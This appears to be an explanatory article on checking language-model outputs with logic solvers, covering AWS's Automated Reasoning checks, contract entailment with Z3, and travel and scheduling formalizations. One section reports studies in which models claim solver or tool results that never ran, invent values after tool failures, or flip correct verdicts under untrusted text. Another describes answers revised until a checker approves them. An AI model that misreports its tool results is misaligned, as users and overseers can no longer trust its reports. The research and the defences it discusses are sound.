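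Even a Valid finding covers only what the policy's variables can express. In an example from the user guide, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the claim may be found Valid. The finding will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but that helps only if the application checks the list.

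AWS's developer reference page for *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding* describes Valid claims as "definitively true". But under the condition in the table, they are true if the premises and the policy model are true. For example, a passenger who exaggerates a delay can get a Valid answer that promises a refund.

### Whether $35.40 is enough

The visitor can pay with or without credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
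|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Senior discount | −$15.00 (40%) | −$9.375 (25%) |
| Processing fee | +$10.00 | +$10.00 |
| Fee before tax | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash needed after credits | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Price of the credits | – | $9.00 |
| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Expense with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits the visitor is 35 cents short, and with 15 credits the visitor has 6 cents to spare. No other number of credits works. Ten would bring the total to $37.54, and 20 would exceed half of the fee.

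The solver therefore returns Satisfiable and prints both situations, one with credits and one without. An and colleagues gave the same question to two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both accepted the chatbot's answer. Both models inferred that credits would make the visit more expensive because they reduce the discount, but neither calculated the price.

In ordinary English, "not enough" is wrong because the visitor can choose to buy credits. The formulas treat the number of credits as an unknown fact instead of a choice. A plain "yes, you can visit" would also be Satisfiable, because it is false if the visitor uses no credits. To follow from the rules, the answer has to mention the credits, which the visitor also needs to know about.

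The result also depends on what "final expense" means. The calculation applies the tax to what the visitor spends, including the $9 for credits. If the tax applied to the $38.125 fee instead, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The solver can't determine which reading is correct, so someone at the park has to decide.

### Ten wrong approvals out of 179

For their main test, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added or relabelled 186 that should not pass. To make wrong answers, they removed a condition, reversed a yes or no, or merged contradictory answers. They ran each of the 563 items three times using unvetted policy models, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

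Their main measure is what they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions).

With 10 wrong approvals, this is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The table also gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of bad answers that passed, precision, which is the share of approvals that were right, and recall, which is the share of correct answers that passed:

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall |
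|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's checks, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 2.5% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three-model judge, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 5.4% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 8.8% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
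| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% | 5.9% | 86.4% | 18.6% |

A checker would score 100% on soundness if it approved nothing, and 67% if it approved everything, since two thirds of the answers are correct. If it approved 179 answers at random, it would average about 96.5%. The improvement from 96.5% to 99.4% is real, but much smaller than a reader might assume from the 99.4% alone.

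Of the 179 answers that Amazon's checks approved, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. The solver had proved all ten claims, so unless it has a bug, the mistakes were in the policy models, the translations or the benchmark's labels.

The three-model judge, which uses language models without a solver, was wrong in 30 of 396 approvals, or 7.6%. The difference between this rate and that of Amazon's checks could be due to chance, particularly since the decisions come from only 563 items. Amazon's checks have higher soundness mainly because they approve fewer answers. With a single translation, they approved 344 answers, closer to the judge's 396, and their soundness was almost the same. One judge with extended reasoning approved nearly four times as many answers as the full system, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong.

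Unlike a judge, the solver identifies the rules behind each finding and lets staff correct a faulty rule once for all future answers.

LINC scored even higher on soundness, but it approved only 76 answers and failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689. Logic-LM failed on 1,149. An answer that can't be formalized counts as not approved, so these failures can't lower soundness. Amazon's checks failed only five times, probably in part because they don't retranslate the whole policy for each question.

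Requiring three translations to match, instead of relying on one, reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169.

### Why Amazon accepts low recall

An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can raise its soundness score by abstaining, so they also report recall. They chose soundness after feedback from customers whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day. These customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. In a regulated industry, wrongly promising someone an interest-free loan does more harm than holding back a correct answer, which the system can revise or pass to an employee.

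This argument is reasonable, but the checks hold back many answers. If a chatbot gave 10,000 answers a day with the same mix as the benchmark, the checks would approve about 1,000 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, and hold back about 5,700 correct ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those correct answers could be approved after revision and how many employees are available to handle the rest.

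A better chatbot would make the approvals more trustworthy. If only 5% of its answers were bad, instead of the benchmark's 33%, and the other rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong. But those rates might change, because a good chatbot's remaining mistakes may be subtler than a reversed yes or no.

### The 99% on the product pages

AWS has described the performance of its checks in different ways in its marketing. In the preview notice, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), it advertised "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses".

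On the benchmark, the checks recognised 14.9% of correct responses. Their accuracy in the usual statistical sense, the share of all decisions that are right, was 42.4%. Of the published measures, only soundness is above 99%. Soundness concerns wrong approvals, whereas most readers would take the claim of up to 99% to mean the share of correct responses that the checks recognise.

Neither the Sydney notice nor the product page, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, defines accuracy or names a test. The figure may come from a different test, perhaps one with vetted policies, and "up to" allows for worse results elsewhere. But a company that read only these pages could easily expect nearly every correct answer to pass.

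The product page also advertises "provably truthful responses". The user guide makes the narrower claim that validation is mathematically sound if the translation is correct, and warns that the translation may contain errors because language models do it.

### A correct answer judged Impossible

To measure the effect of vetting, An and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy twice, once automatically and once with several hours of human correction. They tested both versions on 62 items, which came from the policy's own text, a language model and three people:

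| | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without vetting | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| With vetting | 20 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 45.5% |

Vetting the policy nearly doubled the number of correct answers that passed and removed both wrong approvals. But the sample is small. Even if 14% of approvals were wrong in the long run, a run of 20 correct approvals would occur about 5% of the time. The people who vetted the policy also ran some of the tests while they worked, and only about a third of the items were held out.

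One item concerned a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that then departed. The chatbot answered, correctly, that the passenger could get a refund. The unvetted policy model contained these two rules:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)
    isRefundEligible)
```

The first rule comes from a general statement near the start of the policy that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. The second comes from a list of exceptions later in the policy. A human reader understands that the exceptions override the general statement, but the language model had turned both into rules without exceptions. The first rule denies this passenger a refund and the second grants it, so the finding was Impossible.

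Checking the rules for consistency before any question arrives might not reveal this problem, because the two rules are satisfiable together, as in the case of a passenger who travelled as planned. They conflict only for someone who was denied boarding and didn't travel, and whose flight departed. One repair is to add "and the reason was not denied boarding" to the conditions of the first rule, with similar additions for the other exceptions.

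An and colleagues consistently traced Impossible findings to subtle conflicts of this kind. When a translation was ambiguous or missing, they usually had to add or revise a variable.

Other problems were in the policy itself. Passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes those who waited and flew anyway. It is also unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. The airline has to decide these questions, because a more careful translation can't answer them.

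### Revising answers until they pass

If an answer isn't Valid, a language model can rewrite it using the solver's feedback. For an Invalid answer, the feedback includes the rules the answer breaks. For a Satisfiable one, it includes one situation in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. In the park example, the two situations would show that the answer depends on credits.

An and colleagues tried this with vetted policies from six businesses. At first 9% of the answers were Valid, and after three rounds 46% were. Success depended heavily on the original finding:

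| Original finding | Became Valid within five rounds |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| No translations | 40.0% |
| Translation ambiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

For Invalid and Satisfiable answers, the solver's feedback identifies something the language model can fix in the text. But rewording the denied-boarding answer can't resolve a conflict between two rules. Ambiguous and missing translations also tend to need a change to the policy model.

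The 46% refers to answers that the checker approved, and repeated revision gives a model several chances to find wording that passes for the wrong reason. In a second experiment relevant to this risk, An and colleagues used each of several checkers to guide up to ten rounds of revision on the adapted ConditionalQA. The share of approved answers rose from 10.5% to 23.6% with Amazon's checks, from 23.8% to 77.6% with a three-model judge, and from 42.0% to 99.8% with a single judge.

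Fourteen of the questions had no answer in the source documents, so a reliable checker should have approved no answers to them. After revision, Amazon's checks had approved answers to one of these questions, the three-model judge to nine, and the single judge to all fourteen. This is the paper's best evidence for using a solver. The judges' approvals were almost as reliable as the solver's on a first attempt, but the judges were much more likely than the solver to approve an answer after repeated attempts.

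### Costs and untested cases

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average because of the three translations, and it can begin only after the chatbot finishes its answer. Vetting takes hours even for a single airline's refund policy. According to An and colleagues, numerical tables, cross-references and implicit assumptions are hard to formalize without human help, and ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits are common sources of mistranslation. They expect translation to improve with better or specially trained models. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) works toward this by generating questions and answers from policy documents and pairing them with SMT-LIB translations.

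They also caution that their mechanically altered answers may not resemble real chatbot mistakes. A reversed yes or no contradicts the policy directly, whereas a chatbot might apply last year's fee or confuse two kinds of ticket. Their version of ConditionalQA is not public, so outside researchers can't rerun the test on the same items or examine the ten wrong approvals.

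## Checking what a contract implies

An airline can resolve an ambiguity in its own policy model by deciding what the policy should mean, but one party to a signed contract can't do that alone. Its lawyers have to work out what the existing words imply. They use legal norms and business practice to do this, while a solver has only the formulas it receives.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Know Your Limits* by giving Z3 clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, in which a party that receives confidential information promises to protect it. The clauses come from *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a collection built from 607 agreements. For each agreement, annotators decided whether each of 17 fixed statements follows from it, conflicts with it or goes unmentioned. One statement is that some obligations may survive the end of the agreement.

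### Strict definitions and 71 changed labels

Wang and colleagues replaced the original labels with ones based on the usual solver test. A statement H is **entailed** by a clause P if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, **contradicted** if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable, and **neutral** otherwise.

A neutral statement may be about a different subject from the clause, or it may need one more assumption to follow from it. The software rejects any formalization whose premises conflict, because conflicting premises imply every statement.

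People applied these definitions by hand, with these results:

| Original label | New label | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Neutral | 71 |
| Contradicted | Neutral | 18 |
| Neutral | Entailed | 14 |
| Neutral | Contradicted | 4 |
| Entailed | Contradicted | 1 |
| Contradicted | Entailed | 1 |

Wang and colleagues write that they relabelled 400 examples, but their published label totals add up to 500. They changed 109 labels, which is 27% of 400 or 22% of 500. Most of the changes were from entailed or contradicted to neutral, and only two were between entailed and contradicted.

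*Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, a companion paper by Wang and Gilpin (2026), stresses that the original labels were not errors. A lawyer may rely on a norm that the contract doesn't state, and the conclusion can then be legally sound but formally invalid.

### An assumption the clause leaves out

One clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose of its disclosure. The statement to test is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. The two sound alike, and a lawyer could easily treat the second as a consequence of the first. For an arbitrary purpose p, the test looks like this:

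```
(declare-const used Bool)      ; recipient uses the information for p
(declare-const disclosed Bool) ; p is the purpose of the disclosure
(declare-const stated Bool)    ; the agreement states p
(assert (=> used disclosed))      ; the clause
(assert (not (=> used stated)))   ; the statement, negated
(check-sat)                       ; verdict: sat
```

In the counterexample, the first two variables are true and the third is false. Suppose a company gives a buyer its customer list to value the business, but the agreement never mentions a valuation. A buyer who uses the list for the valuation obeys the clause, but the agreement doesn't state that purpose. The solver also returns "sat" when the statement itself is asserted, because both the clause and the statement hold if, for instance, the buyer never uses the list. The correct label is therefore neutral.

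The missing assumption is that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the line `(assert (=> disclosed stated))` is added, the first query returns "unsat", so the statement is entailed.

This assumption may be stated elsewhere in the contract, so it needn't come from legal background knowledge. Koreeda and Manning's annotators judged each statement against the whole contract, whereas Wang and colleagues test it against a passage and leave links between clauses to future work. If another paragraph of the contract defines the purpose, the original label is correct even under the strict definition. Some of the 71 changes may therefore come from the shorter text rather than the stricter logic.

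Wang and Gilpin propose showing a lawyer the smallest set of assumptions that would settle a neutral case and asking whether contract law or the context establishes them. Here the lawyer would check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. If it does, the statement is entailed, and if not, the contract leaves it open. The lawyer would answer one narrow question instead of listing all the relevant background in advance.

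Size can't be the only criterion for choosing which assumptions to add, because adding the statement itself always makes it entailed, and that is a single assumption. A useful system would have to restrict the candidates to assumptions that a lawyer can judge separately from the conclusion.

### Five models, with and without Z3

The experiment used 610 items because Wang and colleagues added altered versions of some statements that had become neutral. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which is among today's strongest.

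Each model picked out the relevant parts of the clause, chose common names for expressions with the same meaning, and translated the clause and the statement into first-order logic. The prompt also told it to write down background assumptions as explicit formulas. Then either the model classified the item from the formulas, or Z3 did. For comparison, the models also classified the items directly, once with the annotators' guidelines as the prompt and once with the formalization prompt. These are the percentages of correct labels:

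| Model | Direct, guidelines | Direct, formalization prompt | Model judges formulas | Z3 judges formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Always choosing the most common label would score 48%, which is more than DeepSeek or Llama achieved with Z3.

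Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. Claude clearly improved, gaining 20 points when it wrote formulas and judged them itself instead of answering directly under the guidelines. With the same method, Qwen and Llama gained four points or less, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly worse.

All five models scored lower when Z3 evaluated the formulas. A missing rule can lower scores in this way. Suppose a clause requires the recipient to return all materials, and the statement being checked is that the recipient may keep some. If the formalization uses separate symbols for "returns" and "retains" but has no rule that someone who has returned everything retains nothing, both queries return "sat" and the result is neutral. This counts as an error if the correct label is "contradicted".

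A language model that judges the same formulas can read the names "returns" and "retains", recall what the words mean and answer "contradicted". That answer matches the label but doesn't follow from the formulas. Z3 doesn't use the meanings of the names, so renaming the symbols x and y wouldn't change its verdict. Z3's score reflects how complete the formulas are, while the model's score also reflects what it knows about English and contracts. Z3 can therefore score lower even though only Z3 is certain to have applied the logic.

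The types of error fit this explanation. Claude labelled neutral items as entailed in 20.3% of all cases when it answered directly from the guidelines and in 8.9% when it judged the formulas. With Z3, the figure was 3.9%. Z3 more often made the opposite error. With DeepSeek's formulas, it labelled entailed items as neutral in 21.5% of cases and neutral items as entailed in 1.1%.

Models also overlooked constraints that were in the formulas, such as a universal rule nested inside a statement that something exists. Z3 then found the correct definite answer that the model missed. The rate of these misses ranged from 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS to 4.4% for Claude.

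The error rates reported for Claude are inconsistent, which affects the main comparison. The errors listed by type add up to 12.0% with Z3 and 19.8% without it, which would put Z3 ahead, but the overall scores imply error rates of 25.5% and 17.0%. The 8.5-point advantage for Claude's own judgment is therefore weak evidence.

### How much the labels can settle

Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the labels. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's κ corrects for this. With p for the observed agreement and c for the agreement expected by chance,

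κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

The published κ of 0.627 implies that c is about 49%. It also means that the annotators' agreement was about 63% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a level usually called substantial.

A logician settled the disagreements, which were mostly about whether an item was entailed or neutral. Z3 and the models also differ most on this distinction, so a slightly different view of what counts as entailed could change the ranking of the methods.

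Some of the examples are debatable. One clause covers all information disclosed, regardless of the way or form of disclosure. The annotators labelled the clause neutral on whether confidential information may include information conveyed verbally, although speaking is surely a way of disclosing something. Their guidelines also say that permission to disclose information to affiliates does not entail permission to disclose it. That is right if the second permission means "to anyone", but not if it means "to someone". Z3 could return either result, depending on which formula the language model writes.

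So the labels give only moderate support to any claim about which method is more accurate. The claim that Z3 applied the logic doesn't depend on the labels, because Z3's verdict follows from the formulas.

### Invented axioms and broken programs

Z3 can reach conclusions that a contract doesn't support if the formulas add assumptions to it. One clause in the study requires either party to return all materials on request, within a number of days left blank. The statement to be checked against this clause is that the recipient may retain some confidential information even after returning or destroying such information. The model's formalization added several axioms about permissions, return obligations and duties that survive the agreement, none of which is in the clause.

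If one of the added axioms allowed the recipient to keep an archive copy, Z3 could prove the statement from it, just as a false premise can make a wrong step pass in VeriCoT. With Qwen's formulas, Z3 labelled neutral items as entailed in 12.6% of cases, and mistakes of this kind may explain much of that error.

Forbidding background axioms would prevent this, but it would also make more statements neutral, including those that follow from an undisputed assumption. A better precaution is to keep the added axioms separate from the clause and run the query with and without them. If the statement is entailed only when the axioms are included, a lawyer can review them before anyone relies on the result.

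Many formalizations also failed as programs. The models wrote Python code for Z3, often with mismatched types, badly formed statements about "every x", or variables used outside their scope. Llama mixed Python with SMT-LIB. Wang and colleagues returned faulty code to the model with the error message up to three times. After that, none of Claude's programs were unusable, compared with 6.1% for GPT-OSS, 15.6% for Qwen, 23.6% for DeepSeek and 28.7% for Llama. These figures count programs with contradictory premises as unusable.

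For GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek, the rates of wrong labels and unusable programs add up to roughly the overall error rate, so an unusable program evidently counted as a wrong answer. Among usable programs, the share of correct labels would be about 64% for GPT-OSS, 57% for Qwen and 59% for DeepSeek. Excluding unusable programs removes most of Z3's deficit for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek and nearly half of it for Qwen, though the excluded items may have been harder.

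### Solver results that nobody computed

When the models judged the formulas themselves, the prompt told them to produce the classification by running the solver. Some models reported "entailed" or "contradicted" as if the solver had found it, but when Wang and colleagues ran Z3 on the formulas, the result was neutral. They call this scope laundering, because an informal conclusion is presented as a formal one.

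All five models did this, at rates ranging from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Wang and colleagues don't give separate rates for the other three. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when invalid inputs, which have no solver result to match, are excluded. The 15.6% of Qwen's programs that remained unusable are too few to explain the whole drop, so the excluded cases probably include some programs that failed at first and worked after repair.

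A mismatch shows that the reported classification did not come from running Z3 correctly on those formulas. It doesn't show why, and it is unclear from the study whether the models had a solver to run. If they had none, they should have reported that instead of giving a result. A match doesn't prove that a model ran Z3, because the model may have guessed correctly.

The surrounding software can cause similar false reports. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models with simulated tools such as calendars and weather services. Depending on the model, up to 42.5% of runs ended with a report of a tool result although no tool had run. Among the proprietary models, 469 runs contained no executed call. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer without carrying out the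 request. Pausing the model after each request until the tool returns its output would avoid this.

Invented runs seem to be much rarer in strong models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) confirmed ten cases on a benchmark of 436 problems, eight from ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. It found none from frontier models, though the search covered only the wording of the models' responses. GPT-5.5, a frontier model, did make a milder misreport on one problem about air pollution, where it named the coefficients that the question required but calculated with different ones.

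A model is much more likely to misreport a tool failure when the tool doesn't signal it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call tools that never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of responses, the model either gave an unsupported value or declined for a false reason. This never happened under the same prompt when the tool returned an explicit error, but it happened in 45.3% of responses when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. A prompt that required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering reduced the overall rate to 0.87%.

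The lesson from that test also applies to solvers, although the tools tested were not solvers. A Z3 program that crashes usually produces an error message, but one that finishes without printing a verdict may look like a success. The software that runs Z3 should therefore report a missing verdict as a failure.

The software can also detect invented runs by keeping its own record of tool calls. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that executes each call creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output, and signs it with a key that the model never receives. If a model refers to a call that has no receipt, the call did not happen. On a benchmark with deliberately inserted errors, the system caught 94.2% of references to invented calls. For a solver, a receipt would tie the verdict to one set of formulas,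 so a model could not pass off a result from an earlier version as current. The receipt would still be valid if the formalization contained invented axioms.

### Letting ordinary code state the conclusion

A receipt shows that the solver returned a verdict, but a model may still misstate that verdict to the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) found that untrusted text can lead open models to report the opposite of a correct verdict.

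Their remedy is to have ordinary code print any conclusion that follows from the verdict. For a contract, a short program could run the usual queries and print that the formalized clause implies the statement, rules it out or leaves it open, or that the clause's formulas contradict each other. It would print "no conclusion" for any other result, including "unknown" and errors.

The model can still write an explanation, but the program displays its own conclusion separately and the model can't change it. Checking the model's wording afterwards is no simpler. Huang and Deng prove that a monitor must compute the correct conclusion to catch every reversed one without false alarms, so it might as well display that conclusion.

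This works only if the verdict determines the answer. A client may want to know whether to sign the agreement, how risky a clause is, or whether a court would supply a missing assumption, and no fixed rule can turn "neutral" into an answer to any of these. For the clause about the purpose of disclosure, the verdict is neutral whether or not a court would conclude that the agreement states that purpose. The program can print that the clause leaves the statement open, but a lawyer has to judge what a court would do.

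## Travel plans, schedules and false reports that no solution exists

A language model turns a traveller's request into constraints, or into a program that builds them, and the solver checks whether they can all be met. The traveller wants the result to be "satisfiable", along with dates and prices. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the system reports that the trip is impossible, which can be false if the model made the constraints stricter than the request.

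### One misread constraint

Suppose a user wants to spend five days in Madrid and then Dublin, with at least three days in each. The day of the flight between them counts for both cities. The budget is $800, flights cost $300, and hotels cost $100 a night in Madrid and $120 in Dublin. The user also wants to visit a Dublin museum that is closed on day 4. Let m and d be the days in each city, c the total cost and v the day of the museum visit:

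```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const m Int) (declare-const d Int)
(declare-const c Int) (declare-const v Int)
(assert (! (>= m 3) :named madrid))
(assert (! (>= d 3) :named dublin))
(assert (! (= (+ m d) 6) :named days)) ; flight day counts twice
(assert (! (= c (+ 300 (* 100 (- m 1)) (* 120 (- d 1))))
           :named price))
(assert (! (<= c 800) :named budget))
(assert (! (and (<= m v 5) (not (= v 4))) :named museum))
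(check-sat)                            ; verdict: sat
```

The solver finds three days in each city at a cost of $740, with the museum on day 3 or day 5.

Now suppose the model writes m + d = 5, because the trip lasts five days. Two stays of at least three days add up to at least six, so the solver returns "unsat" and the user is told that a feasible trip is impossible. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark request that invites the same mistake. It asks for four days in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn within seven days, which works only if each flight day counts toward both cities.

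A constraint that is too loose can instead let the solver return an invalid plan. If the model omits the museum's closure on day 4, the solver may schedule the visit for that day, and a user who looks up the opening times will notice the error.

### Suggesting changes to impossible requests

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States. The model described the encoding step by step in English, then turned each step into Python code that looked up flights, hotels and restaurants and passed constraints to Z3. With Claude 3 Opus, 93.9% of 1,000 test requests led to a plan that met every constraint. GPT-4 alone succeeded on 4.4%, even with all the travel data in its prompt. On the smaller validation set, OpenAI's o1-preview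 reached 10% alone and 65% in an LLM-Modulo loop.

When Z3 returned "unsat", the model received the unsat core, looked for alternatives and suggested a change. In one case the core pointed to the first flight. The model found no flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford and proposed another destination.

Hao and colleagues tested these suggestions on 39 impossible international requests and 12 TravelPlanner requests altered to be impossible. Most simulated users had one constraint they refused to change, such as the budget or a destination. Within 20 rounds, an average of 81.6% of the international requests and 91.7% of the TravelPlanner requests ended in a feasible trip. With a limit of ten rounds, the figures were 78.6% and 85.0%, and they fell to 63.7% and 80.0% when the model didn't receive the unsatisfiable core.

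Changing the requests was the right response here because they were impossible to meet. After a false report, the same procedure would change a request that could have been met. For the Madrid trip, it might suggest two days in Dublin, and the solver would then find a plan. That would count as a success in this experiment, although the user would have given up a day in Dublin unnecessarily.

### What later systems achieved

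Pass rates above 90% on TravelPlanner are no longer unusual. *TriFlow* (2025), a multi-agent system that revises its plans up to eight times, reached 91.1% on the validation set, where Hao and colleagues had reached 93.3%. *TREK* (2026), a newer travel benchmark, also includes impossible requests and classifies them by whether the route, a place or the budget makes them impossible.

Solvers have also lost much of their advantage in accuracy. Amonkar and colleagues tested six models on calendars, meetings, trips and logic puzzles. In 15 of 24 combinations of model and task, the models did better by answering directly than by writing a program. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested Gemma 4 31B on 77 problems involving tasks such as rosters, seating and timetables. The model solved 98.7% of them by reasoning step by step and 89.6% by translating them for a solver, even after repairs.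 The solver adds a proof that a solution is optimal, or that none exists, under the constraints it received.

Some preferences are also hard to express as constraints. *TripScore* (2025) criticises solver-based travel planners for mishandling vague requests. When *LLMAP* (2025) applied the SMT approach to routes with optional stops, the solver tended to return routes that went straight to the destination, since a route with no stops violates few constraints.

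### How programs for 100 problems failed

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) examined failures on a much larger scale in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*. Their 100 problems include scheduling bus drivers, sequencing car production and choosing warehouse locations. Any valid solution is enough for 58 of them, and the other 42 require the best one. For each problem, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs that had to work for many sets of data.

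The study compared three types of program. The first was plain Python, in which the model also had to write the search. The second used Python to pass constraints to CP-SAT, a constraint solver from Google. The third used the same solver but stated the constraints in MiniZinc, a language designed for stating them. CP-SAT isn't an SMT solver, but it too can return a solution or report that none exists.

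The models could revise a program up to four times if it crashed, returned the wrong format or ran too slowly, but they received no feedback on whether its answers were correct. The final comparison covered 2,565 sets of data, with 256 seconds for each. The table gives the percentage solved correctly when the prompt asked only for a correct program. The figures in brackets are the percentage of returned answers that were correct:

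| Program | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4 (81.2) | 60.6 (85.6) | 29.1 (60.9) |
| Python with CP-SAT | 70.2 (89.3) | 71.6 (87.8) | 43.9 (83.9) |
| MiniZinc with CP-SAT | 52.2 (92.4) | 54.4 (92.5) | 30.0 (88.8) |

Wang and colleagues sorted the outcomes into five groups:

- **Correct**: the reference check accepts the answer.
- **Suboptimal**: the answer is valid, but a better one exists.
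- **UNSAT**: the reference model has no solution that contains the answer's values.
- **Invalid**: the check rejects the answer for some other reason.
- **No solution**: the program returns nothing usable within 256 seconds.

The label "UNSAT" is misleading, because a program in this group did return an answer. The researchers set the variables in a correct reference model to the answer's values, and the model then had no solution. If a program scheduled the museum visit for day 4, adding v = 4 to the correct trip constraints would give "unsat". A program that wrongly found its own constraints impossible would fall under "no solution", which consists mostly of time-outs. The study therefore doesn't measure how often programs falsely report that no solution exists.

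UNSAT, a report that no solution exists, was by far the most common wrong answer from the solver-backed programs. For Python with CP-SAT, it made up 837 of 939 wrong answers. CP-SAT returns only values that satisfy the program's constraints, so a bad answer points to a difference between those constraints and the reference. Constraints that are too loose let the solver choose values that the reference forbids. If they are too strict, the solver may miss the best answer and return a valid but worse one, or find no answer and return nothing.

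### What the programs had misread

Wang and colleagues audited the 12 problems with the most UNSAT results, which covered 750 of the 837 cases:

| Cause | Share | Example | Where the mismatch arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraints | 38% | The program includes seven of nine stated constraints | In the program |
| Mismatched output format | 36% | In a kidney exchange, the program marks an unmatched pair as its own successor, which the reference forbids | When the reference reads the answer |
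| Wrong template | 16% | A buyer may skip towns, but the program plans a tour of all of them | In the program |
| Misread marker value | 10% | A fuel cost of 0 means a free route, but the program takes it to mean no route | In the program |

So the program misrepresented the problem in about 64% of the audited cases. Many of the remaining 36% may be good solutions in an unexpected notation, because the descriptions rarely specified these conventions. The percentages are also rough, because the researchers assigned one main cause to each problem, or two in one case, and counted all of that problem's failures under it.

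The last two examples in the table don't fully explain the rejections. Requiring a visit to every town and ruling out free routes both make a program stricter than the problem. By the researchers' analysis, a stricter program should give a costlier answer or none, so these programs probably contained another mistake. In the buyer problem, the audit found that some programs had also failed to link the purchases properly to the route.

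Overly strict readings can lead to false reports of impossibility. In one published example, a second version of the prompt asked for efficiency, and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program for a printing problem that tested possible totals of print runs one at a time. To speed up the search, the model added an upper limit that it hadn't proved. The limit made the best total look impossible, and the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 43%.

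### Why a report of impossibility is hard to inspect

A user can check a proposed trip against the request by counting the days, adding up the prices and looking up the museum's opening times. These checks require no knowledge of the formulas and can reveal a constraint that the program dropped. If the user is told that no trip is possible, there is no trip to check.

*LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) describes the same limit for programs that check text against written requirements. When a model answers that no suitable text exists, the program has nothing to check. Some solvers can support an "unsat" result with a certificate, but the certificate proves only that the formal constraints conflict.

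Amonkar and colleagues nevertheless consider wrong plans the harder problem. In their tests, revision fixed most cases in which a program found no plan, but wrong plans went unnoticed. However, their benchmark problems all have solutions, and the calendar prompt includes this fact. A "no plan" result was therefore always a mistake and could trigger another attempt. In ordinary use some requests are impossible, so the software can't treat every such result as an error.

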